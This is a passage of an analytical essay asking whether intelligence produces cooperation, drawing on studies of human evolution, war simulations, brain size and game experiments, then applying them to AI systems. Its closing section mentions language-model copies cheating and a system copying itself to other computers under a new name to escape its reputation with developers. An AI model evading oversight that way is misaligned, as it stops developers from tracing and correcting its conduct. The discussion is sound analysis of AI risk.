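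Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in 1992 that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour, once enough people enforce it. For example, a camp that punishes greed can also punish young men who refuse to join a revenge raid.

### Shared child care

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy traces human cooperation to child care. A human child needs about 13 million calories to reach adulthood, far more than a forager mother can usually provide alone. Yet forager mothers typically have another baby after three or four years, sooner than chimpanzees do. They can because fathers, grandmothers, older children and others help. Great ape mothers, by contrast, rarely let anyone else hold a newborn.

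Hrdy argues that shared care changed children as well as adults. A baby who depends on several people has to attract their attention and work out who is willing to help. Babies who did this better were more likely to survive, so selection favoured an interest in what other people feel and intend. Hrdy thinks this began well over a million years ago, before brains reached their modern size. If so, some of the social skills people associate with human intelligence evolved because babies needed help.

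Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested whether shared infant care predicts helpfulness in 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. An animal could pull a board that brought food within reach of its companions but not of itself. The amount of care that infants received from individuals other than their mother was by far the best predictor of how often members of a species provided food. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that share infant care, did so often, while chimpanzees rarely did. Comparing many species gives better evidence than an account of humans alone. But most of the helpful monkeys belong to one family, so they are not fully independent cases, and the experiment tested only a favour that took little effort and went to familiar companions.

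### Self-domestication

Wrangham, the primatologist who described the "adult-killing club", separates two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an angry response to a threat or insult, as in a bar fight. Planned aggression, which he calls proactive, is a calm attack with a purpose, such as an ambush. Humans show unusually little reactive aggression and a great deal of planned aggression. In 2006, Wrangham and two colleagues estimated that chimpanzees and people in small-scale societies had similar rates of killing, but that chimpanzees made nonlethal attacks on members of their own community 100 to 1,000 times as often.

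In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Wrangham explains this difference by the executions Boehm described. He argues that coalitions of men planned the killing of violent, domineering men, and that over some 300,000 years this removed genes for a quick temper. In effect, people domesticated themselves, much as breeders domesticated dogs. On this account, the executions helped make humans gentle in everyday life while leaving them good at planned killing.

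Brian Hare, who has worked with Wrangham, puts more emphasis on the benefits of friendliness. He argues that more tolerant people could work with more partners and so left more descendants. This explanation relies less on executions, but it requires friendly individuals to gain at least as much from their partners as they lose to aggressive rivals. Hare also thinks that bonobos domesticated themselves, with females favouring or supporting less aggressive males.

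Much of the evidence for both versions comes from foxes. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia, choosing only the tamest. Their descendants sought out human company, and some also had floppy ears, patchy coats or shorter snouts. Human faces and brow ridges also became smaller over the last few hundred thousand years, and Hare and Wrangham suspect that selection against aggression caused the changes in both species.

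This evidence is suggestive at best. In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues showed that Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms where people had bred foxes for decades, and that some of the supposed side effects were older than the experiment. Human faces could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. Self-domestication fits what we know of human temperament, but the bones don't show that executions or choosing friendly partners caused it.

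### War as a cause of altruism

The causes so far work mainly within groups. Darwin suggested that competition between groups also favored cooperation, because tribes whose members were loyal and ready to help one another would defeat tribes whose members were not. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) used a computer simulation to test whether conflict between groups could produce parochial altruism, which combines altruism toward one's own group with hostility toward outsiders.

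The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Two imaginary genes determine whether a person is altruistic or selfish, and whether they are tolerant or parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shares. A tolerant person gains up to 0.026 from peaceful dealings with another group, and a parochial person gains nothing from them. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight. Everyone starts out selfish and tolerant, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), an outline of the program by the same authors.

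In each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial people there are, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile, and a hostile meeting leads to war more often when one side has many more fighters. If 70 percent of one group are fighters and 40 percent of the other, a hostile meeting leads to war 30 percent of the time. The larger force wins 65 percent of these wars and the rest end in a draw. Every war kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides. If one side loses, three-quarters of its survivors die as well, and children of the winners take their places.

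Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15 percent of people were altruists and about 15 percent were parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. In the warlike state, both shares were about 85 percent. Neither trait survived on its own, because selfish group members did better than altruists who weren't hostile, and hostile people who weren't altruists lost trade without winning wars. The traits could survive together because people with both were fighters, and groups with many fighters tended to defeat groups with few, so the rewards of victory went mostly to other fighters. Chance could shift the population in either direction, and the shift from peace to war could take under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

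In the peaceful state, groups cooperate often with each other but their members make few sacrifices for one another, while in the warlike state the reverse is true. A history of friendly trade would therefore not have produced altruism by this route. The psychologist Holly Arrow described war as "both the engine of this coevolutionary process and its legacy" (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2008).

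Choi and Bowles point to an experiment in Papua New Guinea that fits their account. People gave more to members of their own language group. They also paid to punish ungenerous people, and punished more severely when an outsider had been ungenerous to someone in their own group. This shows that parochial altruism exists, but not that war produced it. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes they assume in their model, and that teaching and experience can readily override or redirect people's hostility toward outsiders.

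### If fewer people died in war

In the simulation's warlike state, 3.6 percent of people died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles considered this cautious, because an estimate based on foragers and archaeological sites was more than three times as high. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, then calculated how much altruism a given level of war could support. The largest cost that an altruist could bear without the trait dying out is

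4 × *d* × *s* × [*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*]

where *d* is the share of deaths due to war and *s* measures how much extra altruists improve a group's chance of winning. *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and *n* is the group's size. The 4 comes from two doublings. Half the groups in a war lose, so a group's chance of being in a war is twice its chance of dying out in one, and a winning group doubles in size when it takes over the loser's land.

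For three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Bowles used *s* = 2, *F* = 0.04 and *n* = 26. With these values, the formula gives a maximum cost of about 0.64 times the share of deaths due to war. The last two rows of the table use the same formula with Thomson and Halstead's lower estimate for people before farming.

| Source of the war mortality | Share of deaths due to war | Largest cost to an altruist |
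|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 0.133 |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 0.064 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 |
| Thomson and Halstead, if every killing was war | 3.4% | 0.022 |
| Thomson and Halstead, if half were war | 1.7% | 0.011 |

A fitness loss of 0.03 is substantial, because without competition between groups, selection would reduce a trait with that loss from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in about 150 generations. War caused an average of 14 percent of deaths in both Bowles's 15 archaeological cases and his eight recent ones. At that rate, war could support a fitness loss of about 0.09. If the true figure was 1.7 percent, war could support a loss only about an eighth as large.

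A lower death rate matters less for the willingness to fight, because fighters seldom have to risk their lives when wars are rare. In Bowles's example, a fighter who has a 20 percent chance of dying in each victory has an average fitness loss of 0.2 times the share of deaths due to war. That is below 0.64 times the same share, however small the share is. Rare wars could therefore still favour people who would fight for their group, though more slowly, and chance could outweigh a very small advantage. Everyday generosity requires the same sacrifice in peace as in war, so rare wars could have supported only forms of it that required little sacrifice.

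The result also depends on other guesses. Nobody can measure how much altruists improved a forager group's chance of winning. The value Bowles assumed implies that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its rival would win about 60 percent of the time. The estimates of genetic differences come from recent peoples. Large groups and frequent migration weaken the effect. Foragers often changed camps and married into neighbouring groups, so selection between single camps was probably weak. Selection between larger peoples with different languages is more plausible.

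War is unlikely to have been the only cause of human cooperation. Bowles mentions that other animals also have deadly conflicts between groups, and that the genetic differences between their groups may be similar to those in humans. If war were enough to produce altruism, chimpanzees should be more generous than they are. War may have strengthened cooperation in a species that already shared food and child care.

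Evidence of ancient war therefore makes parochial altruism a more likely cause of human cooperation. If the past was peaceful, other causes must account for more of it. But the cooperation that war favours does not extend beyond the group.

Other pressures favoured cooperation with outsiders. Glowacki lists shared protection from predators and pooled risk among the conditions under which such cooperation can benefit a group. A group whose water hole has dried up gains a great deal from friendly neighbours, especially if the two groups have droughts in different years. But this reciprocity requires both groups to expect that they will want help in the future.

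### Cells, insect colonies and cities

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified several *major evolutionary transitions*, in which things that once reproduced separately joined into a larger whole. Bacteria became parts of complex cells, cells became parts of animals, and solitary insects became members of colonies. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities, industry and now AI to the list. On this view, city dwellers depend on one another almost as cells in a body do, and like those cells they could not survive alone.

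West and colleagues set two conditions for a transition of this kind. The parts must be able to reproduce only as members of the whole, and there must be hardly any conflict between them. The researchers list humans among the species that meet neither condition.

Conflict disappears when the parts can pass on their genes only by helping the whole. Most animals grow from a single cell, so their cells are genetically almost identical and a skin cell loses nothing by leaving reproduction to eggs and sperm. In insects, the transition to permanent colonies happened only where queens mated with one male for life. A worker in such a colony is, on average, as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring (1/2 in each case), so raising either passes on her genes equally well. Larger benefits from working together make cooperation more worthwhile, but they can't replace shared genetic interests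 because each member can still gain by cheating.

*Melipona* bees show that mutual dependence isn't enough to ensure cooperation. Queens and workers can't reproduce without each other, but a worker would pass on more of her genes through her own offspring than through her nieces and nephews. Between 5 and 14 percent of the bees develop as queens, more than the colony needs. Even very old mergers retain some conflict. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, have their own genes, which plants pass on mainly through seeds rather than pollen. Some of these genes make a plant's male parts sterile, which helps the mitochondria at the expense of the rest of the plant.

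Partnerships between species follow the same pattern. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids and pass from mother to offspring, so they can spread only if their hosts do well. Bacteria that move from one host to another gain less from keeping any particular host healthy. Some hosts control such bacteria with rewards and penalties. Legumes, for example, give more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen. This can sustain a partnership, but only while the host can detect and penalise a bad partner.

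A city doesn't tie its residents together in this way. New Yorkers depend on strangers for food and power, but one family can prosper while its neighbours are ruined, and people can leave and raise children elsewhere. Agüera y Arcas also cites the political scientist James C. Scott's argument that farming damaged people's health and freedom for thousands of years, even as their numbers grew.

West and colleagues leave open what happens when traits spread by learning as well as through genes. Ideas, companies and religions might form larger wholes in ways that can't be detected by counting shared genes. But interests would still conflict, because an idea can spread by harming the people who hold it. In the history of life, separate agents have merged into lasting wholes when something aligned the parts' interests.

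### The conditions for cooperation

The causes of human cooperation depend on six main conditions, though no single cause needs all of them.

| Condition | Causes that depend on it | How far foragers met it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Kin selection, mergers of cells and insects | Within families, but most camp-mates were not close relatives | Helpers need some other return |
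| Repeated dealings | Reciprocity, reputation | Within camps and with familiar neighbours, seldom with strangers | Cheating and leaving pays |
| Comparable strength | Reciprocity, coalitions against bullies | Weapons and allies made even strong men vulnerable | The stronger side can take what it wants |
| Mutual need | Reciprocity, partner choice, shared child care | People needed others for food, care and defence | The side that needs less can stop cooperating |
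| Exposure to punishment | Coalitions against bullies, Wrangham's version of self-domestication | Mockery, shunning and sometimes execution | Threats don't restrain a cheat or a bully |
| Rival groups | Parochial altruism | Common, but the amount of war varied greatly | Costly help to the group loses one of its rewards |

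## Whether intelligence itself causes cooperation

Human cooperation depends on conditions such as repeated dealings and mutual need, and intelligence can help people make use of them. Someone who remembers past dealings can avoid cheats, and someone who thinks ahead may pass up a small gain today to keep a useful partner. In experimental games, people who do well on reasoning tests cooperate more than others when cheating is tempting and they will probably meet the same partner again, but in several other games they behave much like everyone else. The evidence on human evolution is less certain, but it gives little support to the idea that intelligence came first and cooperation followed.

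### Three possible explanations

Humans may be both intelligent and cooperative because intelligence made them cooperative (premise 2). But cooperation could have made intelligence more useful, or a third factor, such as a harsh environment, could have produced both. More than one of these explanations could be true. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which group life and intelligence shape each other. It also describes how group life can reduce the need for intelligence, because companions remove some of the uncertainty that an animal would face alone.

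The best reason to think intelligence came first is that human cooperation is mentally demanding. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* lists several abilities that may support it, including self-control, working out what others think, and keeping social rules in mind. People also enforce rules when a breach hasn't harmed them, which kinship and the exchange of favours don't fully explain. But self-control also helps people carry out attacks, such as when they wait in ambush.

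### Why human brains grew

Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years. Size is only a rough measure of intelligence, but fossils preserve little other evidence of it. According to the social brain hypothesis, brains grew because living in complex groups is mentally demanding. Its main support came from Dunbar, who showed in 1992 that primates living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis emphasises the advantage of outwitting one's companions. Both hypotheses explain intelligence as a result of group life, so even if they are right, they don't show that intelligence made animals cooperative.

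DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, challenged the social brain hypothesis. They compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system didn't predict brain size.

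In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien says the project began with two studies that contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females live together, yet both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. DeCasien suggests that fruit favours larger brains because it is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, which may simply make a larger brain possible. DeCasien is less sure about humans, whose brains may have grown for inventing tools and only later been put to social use.

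Later studies give group life a larger role. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, again found a consistent link between diet and brain size in primates, but also some evidence for an effect of social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* used the distance a species travels each day to measure how hard food is to find, and population density to measure social demands. For the frontal pole, a region at the very front of the brain, the two had similar effects. For the brain as a whole, density had a much weaker effect.

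González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model that predicts how large a brain natural selection would favour, given how much energy a brain uses and what challenges people face. These include ecological challenges, such as finding food (McElreath, 2018, *Sizing up human brain evolution*). The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 percent of the challenges were ecological, 30 percent involved cooperation and 10 percent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant, which counts against the Machiavellian hypothesis.

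These figures describe only the mix of challenges, not how much of human brain growth each one caused, so they don't mean that cooperation caused 30 percent of it. In the model, ecological challenges made brains larger, while cooperation made them smaller. According to the University of St Andrews' *Tough times made our brains grow large* (2018), cooperation had this effect because people who cooperate can rely on one another's brains instead of growing larger ones themselves.

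The model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains grew because the genes that affected them also affected ovarian follicles, and so fertility. Brains grew this way only if people faced a difficult environment and, apparently, had a culture that accumulated knowledge.

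Culture could also be the third factor behind both intelligence and cooperation. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) argues that brains grew because larger brains let animals store and use more of what they had learned. Large groups have more knowledge to copy than small ones, so individuals who are good at learning from others gain more from living in them, and brain size and group size could increase together.

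None of these models can settle whether intelligence itself causes cooperation. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that human brain growth happened once and nobody can rerun it as an experiment. Researchers can only check which models fit the fossils, and more than one may fit.

### Models in which both evolve together

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 players, each controlled by a small neural network, over 50,000 generations. Mutations could add or remove network units. Each unit reduced a player's fitness, so larger networks spread only if they scored more points. Every player met every other in a repeated game. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player got 6 points per round if both cooperated and 2 if neither did. If only one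 cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the other player got 7.

Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rare but spreading, because the ability to tell cooperators from cheats was useful then. Cooperation therefore favoured intelligence, but there was little sign that intelligence increased cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In a milder game, where cooperators share in the benefit of their own efforts, the correlation was positive but negligible, at 0.009.

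In both games, larger networks made cooperation more variable, with higher peaks. Players that returned favours helped cooperation spread. Once nearly everyone cooperated, players that always cooperated did just as well with simpler networks and began to replace those that returned favours. That left the population open to cheats, including some that cooperated at first and then stopped. Cooperation collapsed and the cycle began again.

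Dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, describe how intelligence could make cooperation more stable. In their model, people first cooperate because their groups contain many relatives. Suppose that each member of a group of ten can pay 1 to produce a benefit of 5, which all ten share equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5, so contributing doesn't pay among strangers. If the average relatedness to the other nine is 1/4, the return, counting the relatives' shares, is

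0.5 × (1 + 9 × 1/4) = 1.625

which is more than the cost of 1, so cooperation can spread.

Suppose that greater intelligence, perhaps through better hunting methods, raises the benefit from 5 to 12. Each contributor then gets back 1.2, which is more than they put in, even if nobody in the group is related. Greater intelligence leaves a person better off as long as its drawbacks amount to less than 0.7, which is one person's share of the extra benefit. Cooperation that began among relatives can therefore continue after the group's members are no longer related.

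This is probably the best theoretical case for premise 2, but intelligence used in this way can't spread until people already cooperate. It also stabilises cooperation by making each contributor better off, which removes the social dilemma without making anyone more willing to make sacrifices for others. The effect also depends on group size. In a group of 20, the same benefit of 12 would return only 0.6 to each contributor, and strangers would again do better by giving nothing.

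Dos Santos and West also modelled intelligence that lets people take more than their fair share. This kind evolves more easily. It can spread even when people are unrelated and even when it adds nothing to what the group produces, as long as others cooperate enough to be worth exploiting.

Two other models show what intelligence might add once something else supports cooperation. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) finds that the mental abilities needed for teamwork are more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups and later be used for tasks such as hunting. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that infer what others want and believe, and cooperate with those that seem to be like themselves. Cooperation emerged, which suggests that understanding other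 minds helps cooperators find one another. But the agents' willingness to cooperate with their own kind was built in, so the simulations don't show that understanding others is enough to produce it.

### Intelligence in repeated games

Experiments with living people can test the effect of intelligence more directly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play games for money. In many sessions, they separated high scorers from low scorers without telling the students why. The study had 792 participants, including those in sessions that tested personality or mixed high and low scorers.

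In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner, so players could expect three more on average. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 2 points at once, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player lost 23 points in every later round, or about 69 points in total.

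The two groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over 45 minutes, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to low scorers who defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. They compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to follow it.

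The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. High and low scorers gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. After a partner defected, high scorers retaliated at least as often as low scorers did. People who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more, but most of that difference faded with experience.

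The effect of intelligence also depended on the game. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, and neither gains by defecting when the other cooperates. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing unless they coordinate, so taking turns is a fair solution. The researchers also designed a version of this game with a compromise that is good for both players, though each is tempted to take a little more.

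| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from breaking the pattern | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 points | 80–90% cooperation against about 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 points | Little, leaving out one session |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 75% | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | 75% | None | None |
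| Battle of the sexes | 75% | None | Similar earnings, but high scorers took turns more |

The result in the second row is less clear than the others. Cooperation rose in one of the four high-scoring sessions, which the researchers treated as an anomaly. In the other three, it stayed roughly level or fell, as it did among the low scorers. Intelligence was evidently not enough to make people cooperate when the relationship was likely to be short.

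Cooperation also depended on who people played with. When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers, cooperation was higher than in the low-scoring sessions and not significantly different from the high-scoring ones. Earnings also converged over time, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others. But these players didn't know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of the battle of the sexes, high scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred.

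The evidence conflicts on whether more intelligent people cooperate more when they play a game only once. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports an experiment with the result in its title. But in a 2009 study of truck drivers, Stephen Burks and colleagues found that those with higher IQ scores sent more money to an anonymous partner who could choose whether to send any back. When the high scorers had that choice, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

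In 2008, the economist Garett Jones found a similar pattern across whole student groups when he compared 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, a university entrance test. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Proto and colleagues, because selective universities also differ from others in wealth, teaching and perhaps how much students trust one another. Students are also a narrow sample of humanity, as the forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* points out. Two earlier studies measured players' own scores and found correlations of 0.1 and 0.31 between a pair's average score and how often both cooperated. The larger figure came from twins playing against their own twin,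 who had other reasons to cooperate.

These experiments support a limited form of premise 2. Intelligence helps people keep up cooperation that already benefits them, mainly by helping them resist a small immediate gain. The prisoner's dilemma that Proto and colleagues used gave both partners equal power and let neither take the other's points by force.

### Crime and IQ

Hall's main evidence about living people is that criminals tend to have lower IQs. The correlation is real, but poverty is a likely confounder, since Hall also notes that almost all career criminals are "of poor means as well as of lesser intelligence". Poor children are more likely to attend bad schools and to live with lead from old paint and pipes. Both can lower test scores, and lead may also make people more impulsive. Crime records are also biased, because clever offenders may be better at avoiding arrest, and police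 detect robberies more easily than well-planned frauds.

Comparing brothers can reduce these problems, because they usually share a home and a neighbourhood. Thomas Frisell and colleagues did this in 2012 with the records of about 700,000 Swedish men. Those with lower test scores at 18 were more likely to have a conviction for violent crime. The link was weaker between full brothers than in the whole population, but it didn't disappear. Family background therefore seems to explain part of the correlation. Intelligence, or something closely tied to it such as self-control or success at school, may explain some of the rest.

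Even a causal link between low IQ and crime wouldn't show that intelligence makes people good. Hall expects smarter people to be more honest, but honesty benefits people most where courts punish theft and employers check references, so the correlation may partly show that clever people respond to these incentives. Crime figures also leave out most of the violence that governments order. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

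### Whether reasoning made the world less violent

Pinker makes the historical version of the argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Pinker argues that people who reason well find it harder to claim that their interests matter more than a stranger's just because those interests are theirs. Such people can also see that revenge leads to more revenge, and look for a way to end it. Pinker links this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century. But Pinker credits reasoning with only part of the decline in violence, alongside strong states, trade, the growing influence of women and wider contact with other people's lives.

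Pinker accepts that reasoning leads people towards peace only if they care about their own wellbeing and live among others who can affect it. This condition matters for the claim about intelligence in general, because a reasoner whom nobody could harm or help would have no selfish motive to accept a rule that protects everyone equally.

The timing of the decline in violence only loosely fits the theory that rising intelligence caused it. Homicide in western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the early twentieth century, before most of the measured rise in IQ. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while IQ scores kept rising. Some of the best-educated countries fought the two world wars. Reasoning may still have helped, for example by leading people to abolish judicial torture and slavery, but its effect is hard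 to separate from the effects of growing states and trade over the same centuries.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Thomson and Halstead estimate that the median killing rate among recent foragers was about 1.7 times the twentieth-century rate. Their estimate from pre-farming skeletons is about 1.4 times that rate. The gap is much larger for 2000 to 2019, when there were fewer than 10 killings per 100,000 people a year, at most one-thirteenth of the pre-farming rate.

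Thomson and Halstead give two reasons for caution, though Pinker considers both speculative. First, they think that after allowing for the effect of modern medicine, it is no longer obvious that foragers were more violent than people in the twentieth century. Second, twenty years is too short to capture rare, very large wars. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, which averages about 30 deaths per 100,000 people a year over a century. That is at least three times the entire rate for 2000 to 2019, so one such war would change the result for the twenty-first century.

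Future wars could be worse. Thomson and Halstead cite estimates that put the chance of a war between great powers within 30 years at about one in ten. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would, averaged over a century, add about 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which is roughly the rate of violent death they calculated for people before farming. Peace since 1945 has depended partly on nobody using nuclear weapons, which only a very knowledgeable society could build.

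### The argument from variation

Rates of killing vary far more than human biology does. They differed about fiftyfold among the foragers in Thomson and Halstead's sample, and they can change nearly as much within a single country in a decade. El Salvador's official homicide rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. The official count leaves out some deaths, and the government imprisoned tens of thousands of people during the later part of the fall, often without a trial. But Salvadorans' intelligence can't have changed enough in nine years to explain the fall, which accompanied changes in gangs, policing and politics.

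If people with the same biological capacity can be very violent or very peaceful, institutions and circumstances must explain most of the difference. This also weakens any prediction that a general intelligence will cooperate, because knowing that a society's members have human-level intelligence helps little in predicting how violent it is. But comparing societies can't show that intelligence has no effect, because every human society has members with human intelligence and we can't observe how people would behave without it. Even the most violent societies might be more violent if their members were less able to plan and negotiate.

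The obvious reply, from Hall, is that accumulated knowledge also counts as intelligence. People had to invent courts, contracts and constitutions. A society with writing, science and law can achieve more kinds of goals than one without them, even if its members have no more natural ability.

But accumulated knowledge doesn't reliably reduce violence either. Early farmers knew how to breed animals, store grain and build permanent villages, yet their skeletons show signs of violent death more than twice as often as those of people before farming. Accumulated knowledge also includes how to make nerve gas, not just constitutional law. If only some kinds of knowledge make people more peaceful, the claim applies only to those kinds, and someone still has to want to use them. People have usually had a selfish reason to do so, because almost anyone who lives without courts or police could become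 a victim of violence.

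## Whether the human case carries over to artificial agents

An artificial agent might lack people's selfish reason for wanting courts and police, so we can infer little about what machines will do from the fact that humans became cooperative. Most of the conditions behind human cooperation are missing or one-sided between AI systems and people. Language models may still pick up human norms, but those norms would come from human writing rather than from intelligence.

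### How little one lineage can show

Suppose someone is undecided between two theories. On the first, intelligence brings cooperation in almost any species. On the second, humans became cooperative because of how their ancestors lived, with shared food, shared child care and little chance of surviving alone. Cooperative humans might be 90 percent likely on the first theory and 80 percent likely on the second. Learning that humans are cooperative then raises the probability of the first theory from 50 percent to

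(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both theories predict cooperative humans. The probability of the first theory would rise to 90 percent only if cooperative humans were just 10 percent likely under the second. That is hard to believe, because human ancestors met most of the conditions under which helping spreads. All humans count as one case, as in the comparison of species.

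Even a rise of three points may be too much. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses a similar problem with using human evolution to show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if human-level intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone able to ask how easily it evolves would live on such a planet and would find intelligence in their own past. The same goes for any other trait that a civilisation requires.

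Cooperation is probably one of those traits. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simulated learners build virtual artefacts, and groups made more complex ones than any isolated individual could in the same time. Muthukrishna and colleagues define the products of cumulative culture as those no individual could invent alone in a lifetime. A highly intelligent but solitary species would probably never develop writing or science, so its members would never ask whether intelligence brings cooperation. If only cooperative species ask this question, those who ask it will be cooperative on either theory, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

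This conclusion depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom describe two rules for such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from some class of observers, such as the members of civilisations, and the probability doesn't change. The *self-indication assumption* adds that one's own existence favours theories on which there are many observers. If 90 in every 100 intelligent species build a civilisation on the first theory and 20 on the second, the first theory predicts 4.5 times as many civilisations, and its probability rises to 82 percent. But this rule also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it, so I wouldn't base a forecast about machines on the rule.

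Evidence from animals outside the human line avoids the problem, because people could ask the question even if crows and octopuses had never evolved. Humans last shared an ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago and with crows about 300 million years ago. The last ancestor they shared with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom caution that even such distant lineages can share some feature inherited from a common ancestor. Elephants and crows, unlike octopuses, also look after their young for a long time. If long parental care explains why clever animals are often sociable, the pattern gives no reason to expect a clever machine to be sociable.

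Knowing why humans cooperate is more useful than counting the cases in which they do. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an analogy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood. But blood supplies muscles with fuel and oxygen, and an electric motor gets its power through a wire, so someone who knew what blood was for wouldn't expect to find it in the robot.

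### Which of the conditions AI systems meet

Biologists and anthropologists know a fair amount about what made helping worthwhile for humans, so we can check whether AI systems are in a similar position. The systems that matter most today are language models, which are large neural networks. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. Then they train it further on tasks and answers that people or other programs grade. They can run as many copies of the finished model as their computers can handle.

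Copies of a model have identical weights, so they are more alike than human twins. But Hamilton's rule for helping relatives doesn't apply to them in the usual way, because gradient descent adjusts weights to improve the training score, and helping another copy improves the score only if the task rewards it. Copies may still cooperate because they have the same goal. If that goal is to get a particular bridge built, they have little reason for conflict, but they might have many if each copy's goal is a high score for itself. Either way, people don't benefit from the copies' likeness to each other. Hendrycks (2023) observes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

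Repeated dealings carry over only in part. Many conversations with a chatbot last a few minutes, and the next one starts afresh unless the product stores notes. Without them, the model can't return a favour from an earlier conversation. But the company that runs it deals with the same model for months and may hear about misconduct in any of its conversations. A forager who cheated could move to a camp where fewer people knew him, whereas a developer that catches one copy of a model cheating has reason to distrust every copy. The risk of such distrust gives a model a reason to behave well only if it cares what happens after the conversation ends and people can trace the misconduct back to it. A system that could copy itself to other computers and take a new name could escape its reputation.

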